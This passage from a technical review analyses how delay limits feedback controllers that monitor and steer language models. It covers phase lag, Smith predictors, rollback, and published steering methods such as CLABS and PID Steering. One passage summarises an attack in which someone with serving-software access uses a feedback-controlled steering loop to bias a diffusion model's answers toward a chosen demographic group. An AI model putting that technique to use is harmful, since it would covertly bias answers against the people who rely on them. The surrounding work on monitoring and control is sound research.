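The ceiling follows from how a delay affects waves of different speeds. Engineers describe a changing deviation as a mixture of slow and fast waves. A delay shifts all of them by the same number of tokens, which is a larger part of the cycle for a fast wave than for a slow one. This shift is the phase lag:

phase lag = 360° × L / (length of one cycle)

where L is the total dead time. If L is 14 tokens, a wave that repeats every 560 tokens lags by 9 degrees, which hardly matters. A wave that repeats every 56 tokens lags by 90 degrees. At 28 tokens the lag reaches 180 degrees, or half a cycle, and a correction meant to push the deviation down arrives when the deviation is already at its lowest point.

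The loop in the table goes wrong even sooner because its corrections accumulate. Each one changes the deviation from its previous value, which by itself makes the deviation trail the corrections by a quarter of a cycle. The corrections then reinforce the swing if the delay adds only another quarter. This happens when the cycle is 4d + 2 tokens long, which gives the last column of the table. A wave of that length changes by at most 2 sin(π / (2(2d + 1))) times its height between neighboring tokens. A gain of exactly that size supplies the whole change, so the wave sustains itself.

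Engineers summarize the speed of a loop by its crossover frequency, the frequency at which a wave returns at its original size after one trip around the loop. The loop can correct slower waves but has little useful effect on much faster ones. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2008) calculate that a robust loop can tolerate about 30 degrees of phase lag at crossover, and a loop with a smaller safety margin about 90 degrees. The delay can therefore take up at most a twelfth of a cycle in the robust loop and a quarter in the less robust one. With 14 tokens of dead time, the robust loop can correct deviations that unfold over about 170 tokens or more, and the less robust one can correct those that unfold over about 56 or more.

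Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2012) give a similar rule of thumb. The crossover frequency, here in radians per token, should stay below 1/L and preferably below 0.6/L. These limits correspond to cycles of about 90 and 150 tokens. The hallucinated passages in Itkin's data average 11 tokens, so a feedback loop within these limits would be too slow to act on them.

A designer can recover some phase by making the controller respond to the deviation's rate of change as well as its size. This amounts to a crude forecast that extends the current trend in a straight line. Åström and Murray show that the extra phase requires more gain at high frequencies, so the controller also amplifies measurement noise. The other standard remedy is to lower the gain, which makes the loop slower. Notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) recommend designing the controller as if there were no delay, checking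 how much phase margin the delay leaves, and applying one or both remedies if the margin is too small.

In most feedback systems, even stable ones, suppressing deviations at some frequencies amplifies them at others, which Åström and Murray call the waterbed effect. With a delay of 14 tokens and half the maximum gain, the loop above reduces a deviation that repeats every 580 tokens to about a fifth of its original size, but it doubles one that repeats every 58 tokens. An operator who tested the controller only on slow drifts would not notice the amplification.

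### Deviations that grow

Many faults in generated text reinforce themselves, and a small change to the model covers this case:

x(t+1) = a · x(t) − k · x(t−d)

Without correction, the deviation is multiplied by *a* at every token. It fades if *a* is below 1, persists if *a* equals 1, and grows if *a* is above 1.

Delay is least dangerous when deviations fade on their own. *Stability of a Delay Difference System* (Kipnis and Komissarova, 2006) gives a classical result that the loop settles at any delay if a, the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next token, and k, the controller's gain, are positive and add up to less than 1. If deviations halve with each token, a controller could use any gain below 0.5, even with a delay of a thousand tokens. It would have little to correct, though, because those deviations disappear within a few tokens anyway.

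Growing deviations are much less forgiving, because beyond a certain delay no gain works at all. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, analyzes a deviation that grows continuously at a rate p, with a correction proportional to its size. Proportional feedback can stabilize it only if

p · L < 1

A deviation that doubles every ten tokens has a growth rate of ln(2) / 10, or 0.069 per token, so the dead time must be less than 14.4 tokens. The token-by-token equation gives nearly the same limit. It requires a to be below 1 + 1/d, so the delay can be at most 13 whole tokens.

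To see where the limit comes from, suppose the correction is just strong enough to match the growth. At each token, the deviation then changes by p times the difference between its current size and its size L tokens ago. If it has been climbing by b per token, that difference is b · L, so the deviation changes by p · b · L per token. This is less than b when p · L is below 1, so the climb slows. When p · L is above 1, the climb speeds up despite the correction.

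Strengthening the correction doesn't help, because a stronger correction tolerates less delay. Mirkin's formula gives the following limits:

| Correction strength, as a multiple of the growth rate | Maximum p · L | Maximum delay if the deviation doubles every 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Barely above 1 | 1.00 | 14.4 tokens |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 10.9 tokens |
| 2 | 0.60 | 8.7 tokens |
| 3 | 0.44 | 6.3 tokens |

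The controller must correct the deviation faster than it grows, but the delay limits how quickly it can respond without overshooting. When the dead time is close to 14 tokens, the controller can correct only slightly faster than the deviation grows, so the deviation takes a very long time to come down.

According to Mirkin, a controller that also responds to the rate of change raises the limit on p · L from 1 to 2, or about 29 tokens in this example, but adding the running total of past deviations does not raise it. These limits concern only stability. For a reasonable safety margin, Åström and Murray recommend keeping p · L below 0.3, which leaves about four tokens.

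Real controllers also have a maximum strength, a limit that engineers call saturation. *Limitations on Control System Performance* (Åström, 2000) lists it among the factors a designer must consider. A deviation that doubles every ten tokens grows 2.6-fold during 14 tokens of dead time. If the strongest correction can reverse a deviation of at most 100 units, the controller has to respond while the deviation is below about 38.

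### The Smith predictor

The controller in the first table overshot because it repeated a correction whose effect had not appeared yet. In 1957, the engineer Otto J. M. Smith proposed a controller that uses a model of the process to account for such corrections. It is now called a Smith predictor and works in four steps.

1. It feeds every correction into a model of the process without the delay. The model's output is an estimate of what the measurement would be if corrections worked immediately.
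2. It delays a copy of that output by L, which gives an estimate of what the measurement should be now.
3. It subtracts this delayed copy from the real measurement. The difference contains everything the model left out, such as outside disturbances.
4. It adds the difference to the undelayed output from step 1 and passes the sum to an ordinary controller, designed as if the process had no delay.

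In the loop from the first table, the predictor subtracts pending corrections from the measured deviation. At token 0 the deviation is 10 and the controller sends a correction of 10. At token 1 the measurement is still 10, but a correction of 10 is pending, so the predicted deviation is 0 and the controller sends nothing. The correction takes effect at token 3 and the deviation disappears. With the predictor, a gain of 1 works at a delay of two tokens, although it is well above the limit without the predictor.

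This works only if the model is accurate, especially about the length of the delay. If the predictor is set for a delay of two tokens and the real delay is three, it drops the first correction from its pending total one token too early. The measurement is still 10, so the controller sends another 10, and the deviation swings more and more widely. *Predictive Control* gives figures for a process with a time constant of 1 second (the time it takes to complete about 63% of its response). The loop becomes unstable if the real delay is 27% longer than an assumed delay of 2 seconds, or 7% longer than an assumed delay of 8 seconds. Both errors are about half a second, so the percentage error the loop can tolerate shrinks as the delay grows.

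A Smith predictor also can't cancel a disturbance before it has been measured, because it predicts only the effects of its own corrections. For the first L seconds after a disturbance, the process behaves as if it had no controller. *Predictive Control* expresses the total deviation that accumulates after a sudden, lasting disturbance as the sum of two terms. One is proportional to the dead time and no choice of controller can change it, while the other shrinks as the controller becomes more aggressive.

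Because of that fixed term, a predictor gives little protection against disturbances. The chapter compares a simplified Smith predictor with an ordinary controller that responds to the current deviation and its running total, both tuned for the same robustness. The accumulated deviation was 2.4 times the unavoidable part with the predictor and 2 times with the ordinary controller. The predictor mainly helps a system follow deliberate changes, such as an operator raising a target temperature. This is of little use to runtime monitors, which deal almost entirely with disturbances.

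Only a forecast of the disturbance could reduce the fixed term. *Predictive Control* shows that, for processes with random disturbances, the deviation remaining under the best possible controller equals the error in forecasting the process one dead time ahead. Suppose the deviation drifts by an independent random amount at each token. With no extra delay, the best controller leaves a typical deviation equal to one token's drift. With a delay of 14 tokens, 15 drifts accumulate before a correction takes effect, and the typical deviation is √15 times as large, or nearly four times. If part of the drift were predictable, the controller could remove that part in advance.

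The basic Smith predictor fails when deviations grow by themselves. Mirkin shows that the loop may respond well to commands while any disturbance to the process still grows at its original rate. *Optimal Estimation with Sensor Delay* (2022) reaches the same conclusion. The predictor also fails to fully correct deviations that persist without growing by themselves. In the example above, if something pushes the deviation up by 1 unit per token, it settles at 3 units instead of zero. Adding a running total to the controller, the usual fix for such an offset, does not remove it.

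Engineers have repaired the basic form in several ways, and new versions still appear, such as *Modified Smith predictor for unstable linear systems* (2025). Mirkin shows that several repairs, developed independently, lead to essentially the same structure. The controller multiplies the measured deviation by e^(pL), the factor by which it will grow during the dead time, and accounts for the corrections sent within the last L tokens. With a perfect model and perfect measurements, this stabilizes a growing deviation however long the delay.

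The factor e^(pL) applies to measurement errors too. For a deviation that doubles every ten tokens, an error grows 2.6-fold over a delay of 14 tokens, 32-fold over 50 tokens and 1,024-fold over 100. Åström and Murray prove that for every stabilizing controller in this class of systems, the loop's peak response to measurement errors is at least e^(pL). When the peak is high, small errors in the model of the system can also make the loop unstable. At a delay of 50 tokens, an error of about 3% at the worst frequency can be enough.

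The simplest remedy is therefore to shorten the delay. Control Engineering's *How to control processes with large dead times* recommends trying this before choosing a special controller, and notes that moving a probe closer to the valve may be enough. In a language model server, the equivalent is running the monitor's probe inside the generation step or averaging its scores over fewer tokens.

### Halting, steering and rollback

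These results apply to systems that correct repeatedly, not to a monitor that halts generation once. A halt cannot overshoot or cause oscillation, because no later correction depends on its result. The operator therefore has no gain to tune and can act as forcefully as possible, and the main danger is a false alarm. Delay matters only because it gives the fault more time to do harm. If every faulty token does the same harm, doubling the delay doubles the total. If the fault grows, the harm rises faster than the delay.

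Steering can oscillate if the monitor keeps adjusting it. Cheng and colleagues' method, which strengthens steering as the estimated probability of a deviation rises, has the form of a proportional controller. If steering takes several tokens to affect the score, the monitor may keep strengthening it after it is strong enough. A monitor that switches steering on and off can also cause oscillation, because it reacts one dead time late both when the deviation ends and when it returns.

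How strongly delay limits steering depends on how long the effects of a correction last. The gain ceiling assumes that they accumulate. At the other extreme, each correction might affect only one token and leave no trace. If a constant tendency b pushes toward the fault, the deviation is then

x(t) = b − k · x(t−d)

and this loop settles for any gain below 1, however long the delay. At a gain of exactly 1 and a delay of 14 tokens, the fault would appear for 14 tokens, vanish for 14, and return. At the same delay, the ceiling is 0.11 if corrections accumulate.

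Language models probably fall somewhere in between. A steering vector acts only while the monitor adds it, but the tokens written under its influence stay in the context and affect later tokens. The formulas assume fixed gains and proportional responses, while a model's response to steering may change from one passage to the next. They are therefore more useful for identifying risky designs than for predicting the exact gain at which a particular model would start to oscillate.

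The dead time of a steering loop can also be much shorter than the detection delay. An alarm goes off only when the score reaches a threshold, which took 11.5 tokens for Itkin's fastest detector. A controller that steers in proportion to the score can respond slightly to weak evidence from the first token. Its dead time then consists mainly of smoothing, computation and the time that steering takes to work. If these add up to two tokens, the ceiling is 0.62 instead of 0.11. But the controller also steers healthy text slightly whenever the score fluctuates.

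A language model server can roll back a fault by deleting unreleased tokens and restarting from the exact state before it, which most industrial processes can't do. A chemical plant can't unmix a bad batch, so its controller has to correct everything that went wrong during the dead time. Rollback also avoids the limit on controlling growing deviations. If a deviation doubles every ten tokens and the monitor takes 50 tokens to respond, proportional steering can't control it, but a rollback of 50 tokens returns it to its starting size.

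A rollback doesn't remove the cause of the fault, so the next attempt may fail in the same way. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of failing, the server needs two attempts on average. At 90%, it needs ten. The system can get stuck in a cycle of generating, detecting and deleting. With a longer delay, the server generates and discards more tokens in each round, but the fault doesn't get any larger.

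## Do feedback controllers for language models face this limit?

Researchers have built feedback controllers for language models, several with methods taken directly from control engineering. Most avoid the limit on delayed correction because they measure and correct within the computation of a single token. A few correct from one token to the next, and these could overshoot if their readings were delayed. Nobody has tested this yet. In all the published experiments, the controller either gets its readings without delay or gets none.

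### Layers and tokens

*Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes a language model as nested processes, with the pass through the layers inside the loop that generates tokens one at a time.

A controller can run its loop at either level. If it reads the hidden state at layer 10 and corrects it at layer 11, the delay is one layer, or about 0.6 milliseconds in a 32-layer model generating 50 tokens per second. This loop has at most 32 steps and starts over with the next token, so it has no equivalent of the 14-token dead time in the earlier worked example.

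In a loop across tokens, by contrast, the controller reads the hidden state at one token, and its correction affects the readings at later tokens. If the readings arrive several tokens late, the gain ceiling described earlier applies.

A controller that works across layers still faces detection delay. If a fault does not show in the hidden states until its tenth token, the controller cannot correct it during the first nine, even if it reads every layer.

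### Controllers that work across layers

*Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees* (Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso, 2024) introduced LiSeCo, an early feedback controller that places a linear probe at every layer. If a probe's estimate of toxicity exceeds a limit, LiSeCo adds to the hidden state the smallest vector that brings the estimate back down to the limit. Otherwise it leaves the hidden state unchanged. LiSeCo computes each layer's correction separately, because finding the best corrections for all layers together would require working backward through the network at every token. The guarantee covers only the probes' estimates, so how well LiSeCo limits actual toxicity depends on how accurate the probes are.

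Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, adapted the most common controller in industry, the PID controller. Their method, PID Steering, adds this vector to the hidden state at layer k:

u(k) = K_p · r(k) + K_i · [r(0) + … + r(k−1)] + K_d · [r(k) − r(k−1)]

The error r(k) is the difference between two average hidden states at that layer, for example the average over harmless prompts minus the average over toxic ones. The proportional term (P) responds to the error at the current layer. The integral term (I) adds up the errors from earlier layers, so it keeps correcting while a small error persists. The derivative term (D) responds to the change in error since the previous layer and slows the correction as the error shrinks.

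Nguyen and colleagues show that several popular steering methods amount to using the proportional term alone, which leaves a lasting error. They tested the proportional, integral and derivative terms on an untrained 150-layer network and on the open model Qwen2.5-3B. With the proportional term alone, the error leveled off above zero. Adding the integral term removed this lasting error, but the error first swung far past zero. Adding the derivative term made the swing much smaller.

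These swings resemble those of a delayed loop, but they come from the integral term rather than from late readings. The term has accumulated errors from many layers, so it keeps applying a correction after the current error has gone. The same explanation fits another of the paper's results, that a high integral gain made steering less reliable when the proportional gain was low.

PID Steering reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% on Llama-3-8B. The proportional method it extends achieved most of this reduction, reaching 0.68% and 1.21%. Adding the integral and derivative terms lowered the share further by about one standard deviation across ten runs.

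PID Steering also never measures the reply it is steering. It computes all its vectors beforehand from the two sets of prompts, then adds the same vectors to every reply. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) therefore calls it effectively open-loop, meaning it runs without feedback.

Activation-LQR, the method Skifstad and colleagues propose, reads the hidden state while the model runs. LQR stands for linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller that minimizes a weighted sum of the squared deviation from a target and the squared size of the corrections. It needs a linear model of the system, but a transformer block (one layer of the network) is not linear, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each block by a matrix that describes how small changes in its input change its output. They then work backward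 from the last layer to find the best correction at each layer, accounting for how later layers will amplify or weaken it.

At each layer k, the controller adds

u(k) = [β*(k) − v(k) · z(k)] · K(k) v(k)

where z(k) is the hidden state, v(k) is the direction of the trait being steered, β*(k) is the target strength of that trait, and K(k) is the gain matrix from the backward calculation. The bracket is a live error signal. If the hidden state already has the target strength, the correction is zero.

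Recomputing the matrices at every token would be far too slow, so the method computes them once and reuses them. This works only if a block behaves similarly on different prompts. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the matrices for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers of Gemma-2-2B. In the middle layers, similarity was around 0.5 even for prompts on the same topic.

Activation-LQR reduced toxic continuations from 4.16% to 0.18% on Gemma-2-2B and from 5.14% to 0.12% on Llama-3-8B. In the same tests, PID Steering reached 0.86% and 0.70%. The text became less fluent on Gemma, where its perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts it, rose from 8.95 to 12.26.

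Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that uses their live error signal. Comparing it with PID Steering gives some idea of how much the live signal helps. The live version did only slightly better on Gemma (0.80% toxic) and Llama (0.66%). On Qwen-2.5-14B, PID Steering left toxicity at 3.52%, no better than the unsteered 3.26%, while the live version reduced it to 0.60%. The two controllers also aim at different targets, so the live signal may not account for the whole difference.

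The plan in Activation-LQR ends at the last layer. For simplicity, it leaves out autoregression, the process by which each token becomes input for the next, and the controller runs again at every token. Steering still creates a loop across tokens, because a steered token enters the context and influences the next reading. The loop has no extra delay as long as the reading and the correction happen in the same pass. Moving the reading to an asynchronous probe would add a delay, which the paper's error bounds do not cover.

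### CLABS, a controller that works across tokens

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) designed a controller whose feedback loop runs from token to token. Steering every token tends to make text less fluent, so they set a steering budget, the share of tokens that the system may steer. A rule called a gate selects those tokens, and the steering strength stays fixed. Their main gate is CLABS, short for closed-loop adaptive Bernoulli steering.

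CLABS reads the hidden state at the 16th layer and measures how far it points toward the desired behavior. It standardizes this reading into a score s(t), where 0 is typical and 1 is one standard deviation closer to the target behavior. It then computes

e(t) = s* − s(t)

ē(t) = (1 − β) · ē(t−1) + β · e(t)

p(t) = p₀ + κ_p · e(t) + κ_i · ē(t), limited to between 0 and 1

The error e(t) is the shortfall from a target score s*. The leaky average ē(t) gives recent errors more weight than old ones, and a smaller β makes old errors count for longer. CLABS steers the token with probability p(t), which rises with both e(t) and ē(t). The constant p₀ keeps the average steering rate on budget.

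In the main experiments, κ_p was 1, κ_i was 0.2 and β was 0.2, which gives a memory of about five tokens. With these settings, an error of 0.3 at a single token raises the steering probability by 0.31, or by 0.36 if the error persists. The current token therefore affects steering much more than the memory does.

The experiments compared CLABS with other gates that steered the same share of tokens in the same direction with the same strength. One gate chose tokens at random. Two chose tokens where the model's next-token prediction was uncertain, and another chose tokens whose hidden states a separate tool could reconstruct accurately. The last gate, CFP, steered tokens with low scores but had no memory. The tasks were to make text from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B less toxic, more fearful or sadder.

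CFP and CLABS changed the models' behavior most on every task. At the smallest budgets, they had two to three times the effect of the random and uncertainty gates. On the two emotion tasks, CLABS steered about half of the tokens and got 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

A further test on Gemma's toxicity separated the contributions of the two feedback terms, again with half of the tokens steered.

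| Version of the gate | Reduction in toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.12 | 9.8 |
| Leaky average only | 0.15 | 9.0 |
| Current error only | 0.21 | 8.9 |
| Both (CLABS) | 0.24 | 8.6 |

Perplexity without steering was 8.4. Feedback from the current token accounts for most of the improvement. The memory adds another 0.03, but each figure has a standard deviation of 0.02 over three runs, so the evidence for its benefit is weaker.

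Choosing carefully which tokens to steer also preserved the quality of ordinary answers. Eshraghi and colleagues applied the toxicity steering to Gemma while it answered 200 general instructions, and GPT-5 mini compared each answer with the unsteered one. When half of the tokens were steered, GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answer 56% of the time with CLABS and 50% with the random gate. It preferred the steered answer 43% of the time when every token was steered. Fear steering was more disruptive, and the CLABS figure fell to 45%.

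### When the CLABS loop is stable

Eshraghi and colleagues analyze the loop with a simple model of how the score responds to steering:

s(t+1) = φ · s(t) + (1 − φ) · b + g · m(t) + noise

Here m(t) is 1 if the gate steers token t and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the score the text would drift back to without steering. The persistence φ is the fraction of a deviation that carries over to the next token. The gain g is how much steering one token raises the next token's score.

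They prove that the average error settles if two conditions hold:

0 ≤ φ − g · κ_p < 1

0 ≤ g · κ_i < (2 − β) · (1 + φ − g · κ_p) / β

The first condition keeps the proportional correction g · κ_p no larger than φ, so that it never reverses the sign of the error by itself. This is stricter than necessary. Without the memory term, for example, the loop settles for any correction below 1 + φ. The second condition limits the memory term and loosens as the memory gets longer.

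The paper gives no estimates of φ or g, so this example uses assumed values. If φ is 0.9 and steering every token would eventually raise the score by 2, then g is 0.2. With the gains from the experiments, g · κ_p is 0.2 and g · κ_i is 0.04, far below their limits of 0.9 and about 15.

In this example, feedback would shrink a lasting error to about 29% of its original size, or 33% without the memory term. An ordinary running total could remove the error completely in a loop without delay, but the leaky average can't because it gradually discounts older inputs.

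The proof assumes that the steering probability stays strictly between 0 and 1, which may often be false in practice. With κ_p at 1 and a budget of 50%, an error half a standard deviation above or below its average pushes the probability to 0 or 1. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, this would happen at about 60% of tokens. The gate would then behave much like an on–off switch, and we could conclude little about it from the theorem.

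### Adding a delay to the model

CLABS reads the hidden state just before it decides whether to steer that token, and the effect appears in the next token's score, so the loop has no extra delay. Eshraghi and colleagues do not study what happens if the reading is older. The figures that follow are a new calculation based on their model, not a result from their paper.

If the controller uses only the current-error term and its readings are d tokens old, the deviation x from the steady score follows

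x(t+1) = φ · x(t) − g · κ_p · x(t−d)

This has the same form as the delayed loop with fading deviations in the previous section. For φ = 0.9, it settles only if g · κ_p is below these ceilings:

| Extra delay d (tokens) | Ceiling on g · κ_p | Length of one full swing at the ceiling (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 9 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 18 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 32 |
| 14 | 0.17 | 42 |

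One extra token of delay cuts the ceiling on g · κ_p almost in half. The paper's cautious limit of 0.9 would still be safe at that delay, but not at two extra tokens. If g · κ_p is below 0.1, the loop settles at any delay, because φ and g · κ_p then add up to less than 1.

In the example with g · κ_p at 0.2, the loop remains stable with ten extra tokens of delay and becomes unstable at eleven. An inline probe would stay well within this limit, but the slowest guard model mentioned earlier would exceed it because it lags by about 72 tokens.

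Feedback through the leaky average alone is much more sensitive to delay. With φ at 0.9 and β at 0.2, the paper's condition allows g · κ_i up to 17.1. One extra token of delay lowers the limit to 1.4 in the same model. The gains used in the experiments are probably far below both limits, but an operator who relied on the published condition while using readings delayed by an extra token could choose a gain twelve times too high.

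The score in an unstable CLABS loop would stay bounded, because the gate can at most steer every token. In the example, steering can raise the average score by at most 2. The text would probably alternate between stretches of heavy and light steering, and with a delay of eleven tokens, each cycle would last about 35 tokens. The average steering rate could still match the budget, so an operator who checked only the average would miss the problem.

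The ceiling also depends on φ, which may differ between behaviors. A tone that persists for several sentences would have a φ closer to 1 and allow less delay. Measuring φ and g for the target behavior would therefore be sensible before using an asynchronous probe to control steering.

### Diffusion models and the commitment deadline

Feedback loops can also run over other kinds of steps. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a loop for robots that recomputes its error at every time step. Diffusion language models are another case, and there a correction can arrive too late to have any effect.

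A diffusion language model starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over many passes. On each pass, it predicts a token for every remaining blank but commits only some of those predictions. A controller can therefore track how the probability of a particular answer changes before the answer becomes final. It can't do this with an ordinary language model, which commits each token after a single pass.

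*Noise Out, Bias In* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) studies how an attacker with access to the serving software could abuse steering. The controller pushes the model toward a chosen demographic group on questions that don't give enough information to answer. After each pass, it measures the probability of the chosen answer and uses the current error and its running total to set the steering strength for the next pass. The steering direction stays fixed.

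On the model LLaDA-8B, the attack's controller increased the gap between the chosen group and the alternative from 1.8 to 16.7 percentage points. Constant steering at the same average strength produced a gap of only 3.5 points and gave invalid answers 20.8% of the time, compared with 7.8% for the controller. Steering each question at a constant strength equal to the controller's average on that question produced a gap of 8.4 points. Adjusting the strength during generation therefore had a large effect beyond that of setting the average strength for each question.

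Feedback helps most when the required strength varies between questions. On another model, LLaDA-MoE, a well-chosen constant strength beat the controller, with a gap of 25.6 points against the controller's 23.3.

Once the model commits the answer token, steering can no longer change it. In the main setup, the model made 64 passes for each 32-token reply and committed one token on each of the first 32 passes. The controller kept running during the other 32 but had no effect. The linear model that Hashmi and colleagues use to analyze the loop also applies only before the language model commits the answer token.

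Delay in this system leaves the controller fewer chances to correct its steering. Suppose the answer commits on the tenth pass. The first steering command relies on a reading taken before any steering, so nine of the ten commands can respond to the effect of earlier ones. If every reading arrived three passes later, only six could. With the same delay and an answer that committed on the third pass, none could, and the controller would have no more information than one whose steering strengths were set in advance. Lowering the gain, the standard remedy for a delayed loop, would make this worse because the controller would have less effect before the answer commits.

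### Has anyone measured instability caused by delay?

None of these studies did. They differ in what the controller measures and how old the reading is when it acts.

| Controller | What it measures | What it changes | Loop runs across | Age of the reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSeCo | Probe score at each layer | Hidden state, only if the score is too high | Layers | Same layer and token |
| PID Steering | Average difference between two sets of prompts | Hidden state at each layer | Layers | Computed before generation |
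| Activation-LQR | Strength of a trait at each layer | Hidden state at each layer | Layers | Same layer and token |
| CLABS | Score at one layer | Whether to steer the token | Tokens | Same token |
| Diffusion controller | Probability of an answer | Steering strength | Passes | Previous pass |

The overshoot that Nguyen and colleagues observed came from errors that accumulated across layers. Skifstad and colleagues bound the error from treating a nonlinear network as linear. Their bound and the stability theorem for CLABS both assume that the reading is current. The diffusion controller uses a reading from the previous pass, but this is the shortest delay possible in that loop, and the study did not vary the delay.

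The closest example of a delayed measurement is in the CLABS experiments. The two uncertainty gates use a measurement from the end of the previous step, because the model's uncertainty about its next token is unknown until the pass is complete. These gates performed much worse than CLABS, but uncertainty is also a poor guide to toxicity or sadness, so the result doesn't show how much the one-token lag mattered. The gates are also a poor test for oscillation, because neither tries to hold a score at a target.

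Researchers could test this directly with few resources by running CLABS with readings that are 0, 2, 5 and 10 tokens old, keeping the gains fixed, and recording the score at every token. If the linear model is roughly right, the score should swing once the delay is long enough, and the swings should repeat at about the intervals in the table. The original experiments generated up to 128 tokens per reply, enough for about four swings at a delay of ten tokens. Repeating the test at several gains would show whether the ceiling falls with delay as predicted, or whether language models damp the swings in a way the linear model does not account for.

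## How well do interventions work once a deviation has begun?

When an alarm comes after a deviation has begun, some of the text is already wrong. The system can delete that text, try to steer away from it, add a correction or stop. In the experiments so far, deleting the faulty text and trying again has worked better than steering what comes after it, but most of the evidence comes from small or old models.

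### Rollback with steering

Cheng and colleagues ran the most detailed test, of a combination of rollback and steering they call FASB (Flexible Activation Steering with Backtracking). They tested it mainly on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 2023 model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Two fine-tuned language models judged the answers. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by declining to answer.

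FASB's probes read attention heads, the units within each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. Cheng and colleagues trained one linear probe per head and kept the 24 most accurate. At each token, the estimated probability of a deviation is the average over these heads:

p(t) = (1/24) · Σₕ (1 − qₕ(t))

where qₕ(t) is the probability of a truthful answer according to the probe on head h. Checks begin at the tenth token. If p(t) exceeds a threshold of 0.4, the system deletes the last ten tokens and generates them again. This time it adds r times each probe's weights to the output of its head, where

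r = 60 · p(t)

FASB computes r once, at the alarm, and keeps it for the rest of the answer, so it makes a single correction and can't oscillate.

| Version | Truthful and informative score | Multiple-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5 | 33.4% |
| Steer every answer from the start | 76.1 | 38.3% |
| Decide from the question alone | 72.6 | 41.9% |
| Steer after the alarm, no rollback | 62.1 | 35.0% |
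| Roll back ten tokens and steer (full method) | 80.6 | 48.7% |
| Full method with a fixed strength | 82.1 | 43.0% |
| Restart the answer after the alarm and steer | 81.6 | 48.8% |
| Judge the finished answer, then restart and steer | 82.0 | 50.7% |

Rollback scored 18 points higher on the main measure than steering from the alarm onward. Cheng and colleagues also point out that this late steering scored below no steering, and conclude that it comes too late to help.

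Other results in the same paper cast doubt on the comparison with no steering. With the threshold at 0.9, the monitor should almost never fire, so the score should be close to the 66.5 measured without steering, but it was 54.9. With the steering strength cut from 60 to 2, it was 56.7. In both cases the share of informative answers fell from 99.5% to 84.4%, which the paper doesn't explain. If something else in the setup lowers the score, the right baseline for late steering is about 55 to 57, and late steering raised the score by five to seven points. Late steering also did slightly better than no steering on the multiple-choice questions.

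The advantage of rollback over late steering is much larger, but its size is also uncertain. Cheng and colleagues tuned the strength and threshold for the full method, and they report no separate tuning for the version without rollback. Rollback also both removes the faulty tokens and starts the steering earlier. The paper doesn't include a version that deletes ten tokens and regenerates them without steering, which would help to separate these effects.

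The threshold experiments may be better evidence about delay. Raising the threshold makes the alarms later while everything else stays the same:

| Threshold | Alarms in first 10 tokens | Alarms at 10–20 | Alarms at 20–50 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 304 | 94 | 9 | 80.6 |
| 0.5 | 166 | 159 | 75 | 78.4 |
| 0.6 | 21 | 109 | 222 | 63.3 |

At a threshold of 0.6, most alarms came after token 20, so a ten-token rollback left at least the first ten tokens in place. The score fell by 17 points, even though the monitor still fired 86% as often as at 0.4. Late alarms are a more likely cause of the drop than the excessive intervention Cheng and colleagues suggest, because the system intervened less often at 0.6 than at 0.4.

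FASB was also less selective than its design suggests. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, and Cheng and colleagues cross-validated over two runs. If the counts in the table come from one half of the questions, the monitor fired on nearly every answer at a threshold of 0.4, although the unsteered model was truthful two thirds of the time. A threshold of zero triggers a rollback on every answer at the first check, and it scored 78.2. Most of the benefit therefore came from steering answers from near the beginning, and choosing which answers to steer added only about two points.

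### Why a fixed strength scored higher

Adjusting the strength to the size of the deviation didn't improve the main score. A fixed-strength version scored 82.1, 1.5 points more than the full method. With 817 questions, chance alone gives a typical error of about 1.4 points, so the two may be equally good. Few answers seem to reach a deviation probability much above 0.7, so in most cases the proportional rule can vary the strength only between about 24 and 42.

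The score also combines truthfulness and informativeness, and stronger steering makes answers more truthful but less informative. At a strength setting of 100, 98% of the answers were truthful but only 19% were informative. Raising the setting just from 60 to 65 lowered the score by seven points. A fixed strength may simply have come closer to the best balance than the proportional rule did. On the multiple-choice questions, which don't reward informativeness, the proportional rule did better by almost six points.

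Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, use proportional steering without any alarm. At each layer, a probe estimates how much the current token resembles toxic text, and the system mixes the original and the steered hidden state in that proportion:

new state = (1 − g) · original state + g · steered state

where g is the probe's output, between 0 and 1. In their tests, this gave a better tradeoff between reducing toxicity and preserving the model's other abilities than steering every token equally. It still can't remove a token that the model has already written.

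### How far back to go

Cheng and colleagues compared rollbacks of 2, 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and longer ones generally scored higher. However, rollback length also determines when FASB makes its first check, so with a length of 20 it bases that check on 20 tokens of the answer instead of only a few. The test therefore can't show how much of the improvement came from deleting more text and how much from better decisions.

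At a threshold of 0.4, three quarters of the alarms came at the first check, when the answer was ten tokens long, so the standard ten-token rollback usually deleted the whole answer. This explains why restarting every flagged answer from the beginning scored only one point higher.

*Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) reports the opposite pattern. Its monitor looks for an abrupt change in the hidden states while the model solves mathematics problems, then rolls back and steers. On 100 problems, accuracy was 28.8% without rollback, 44.3% with a rollback of one token, 41.8% with two and 39.1% with three. The paper attributes the decline from one token to three to overfitting to the steering direction. The decline may also be chance, because it is about five points, or roughly one standard error with 100 problems. The 15.5-point gain from rolling back one token is less likely to be chance.

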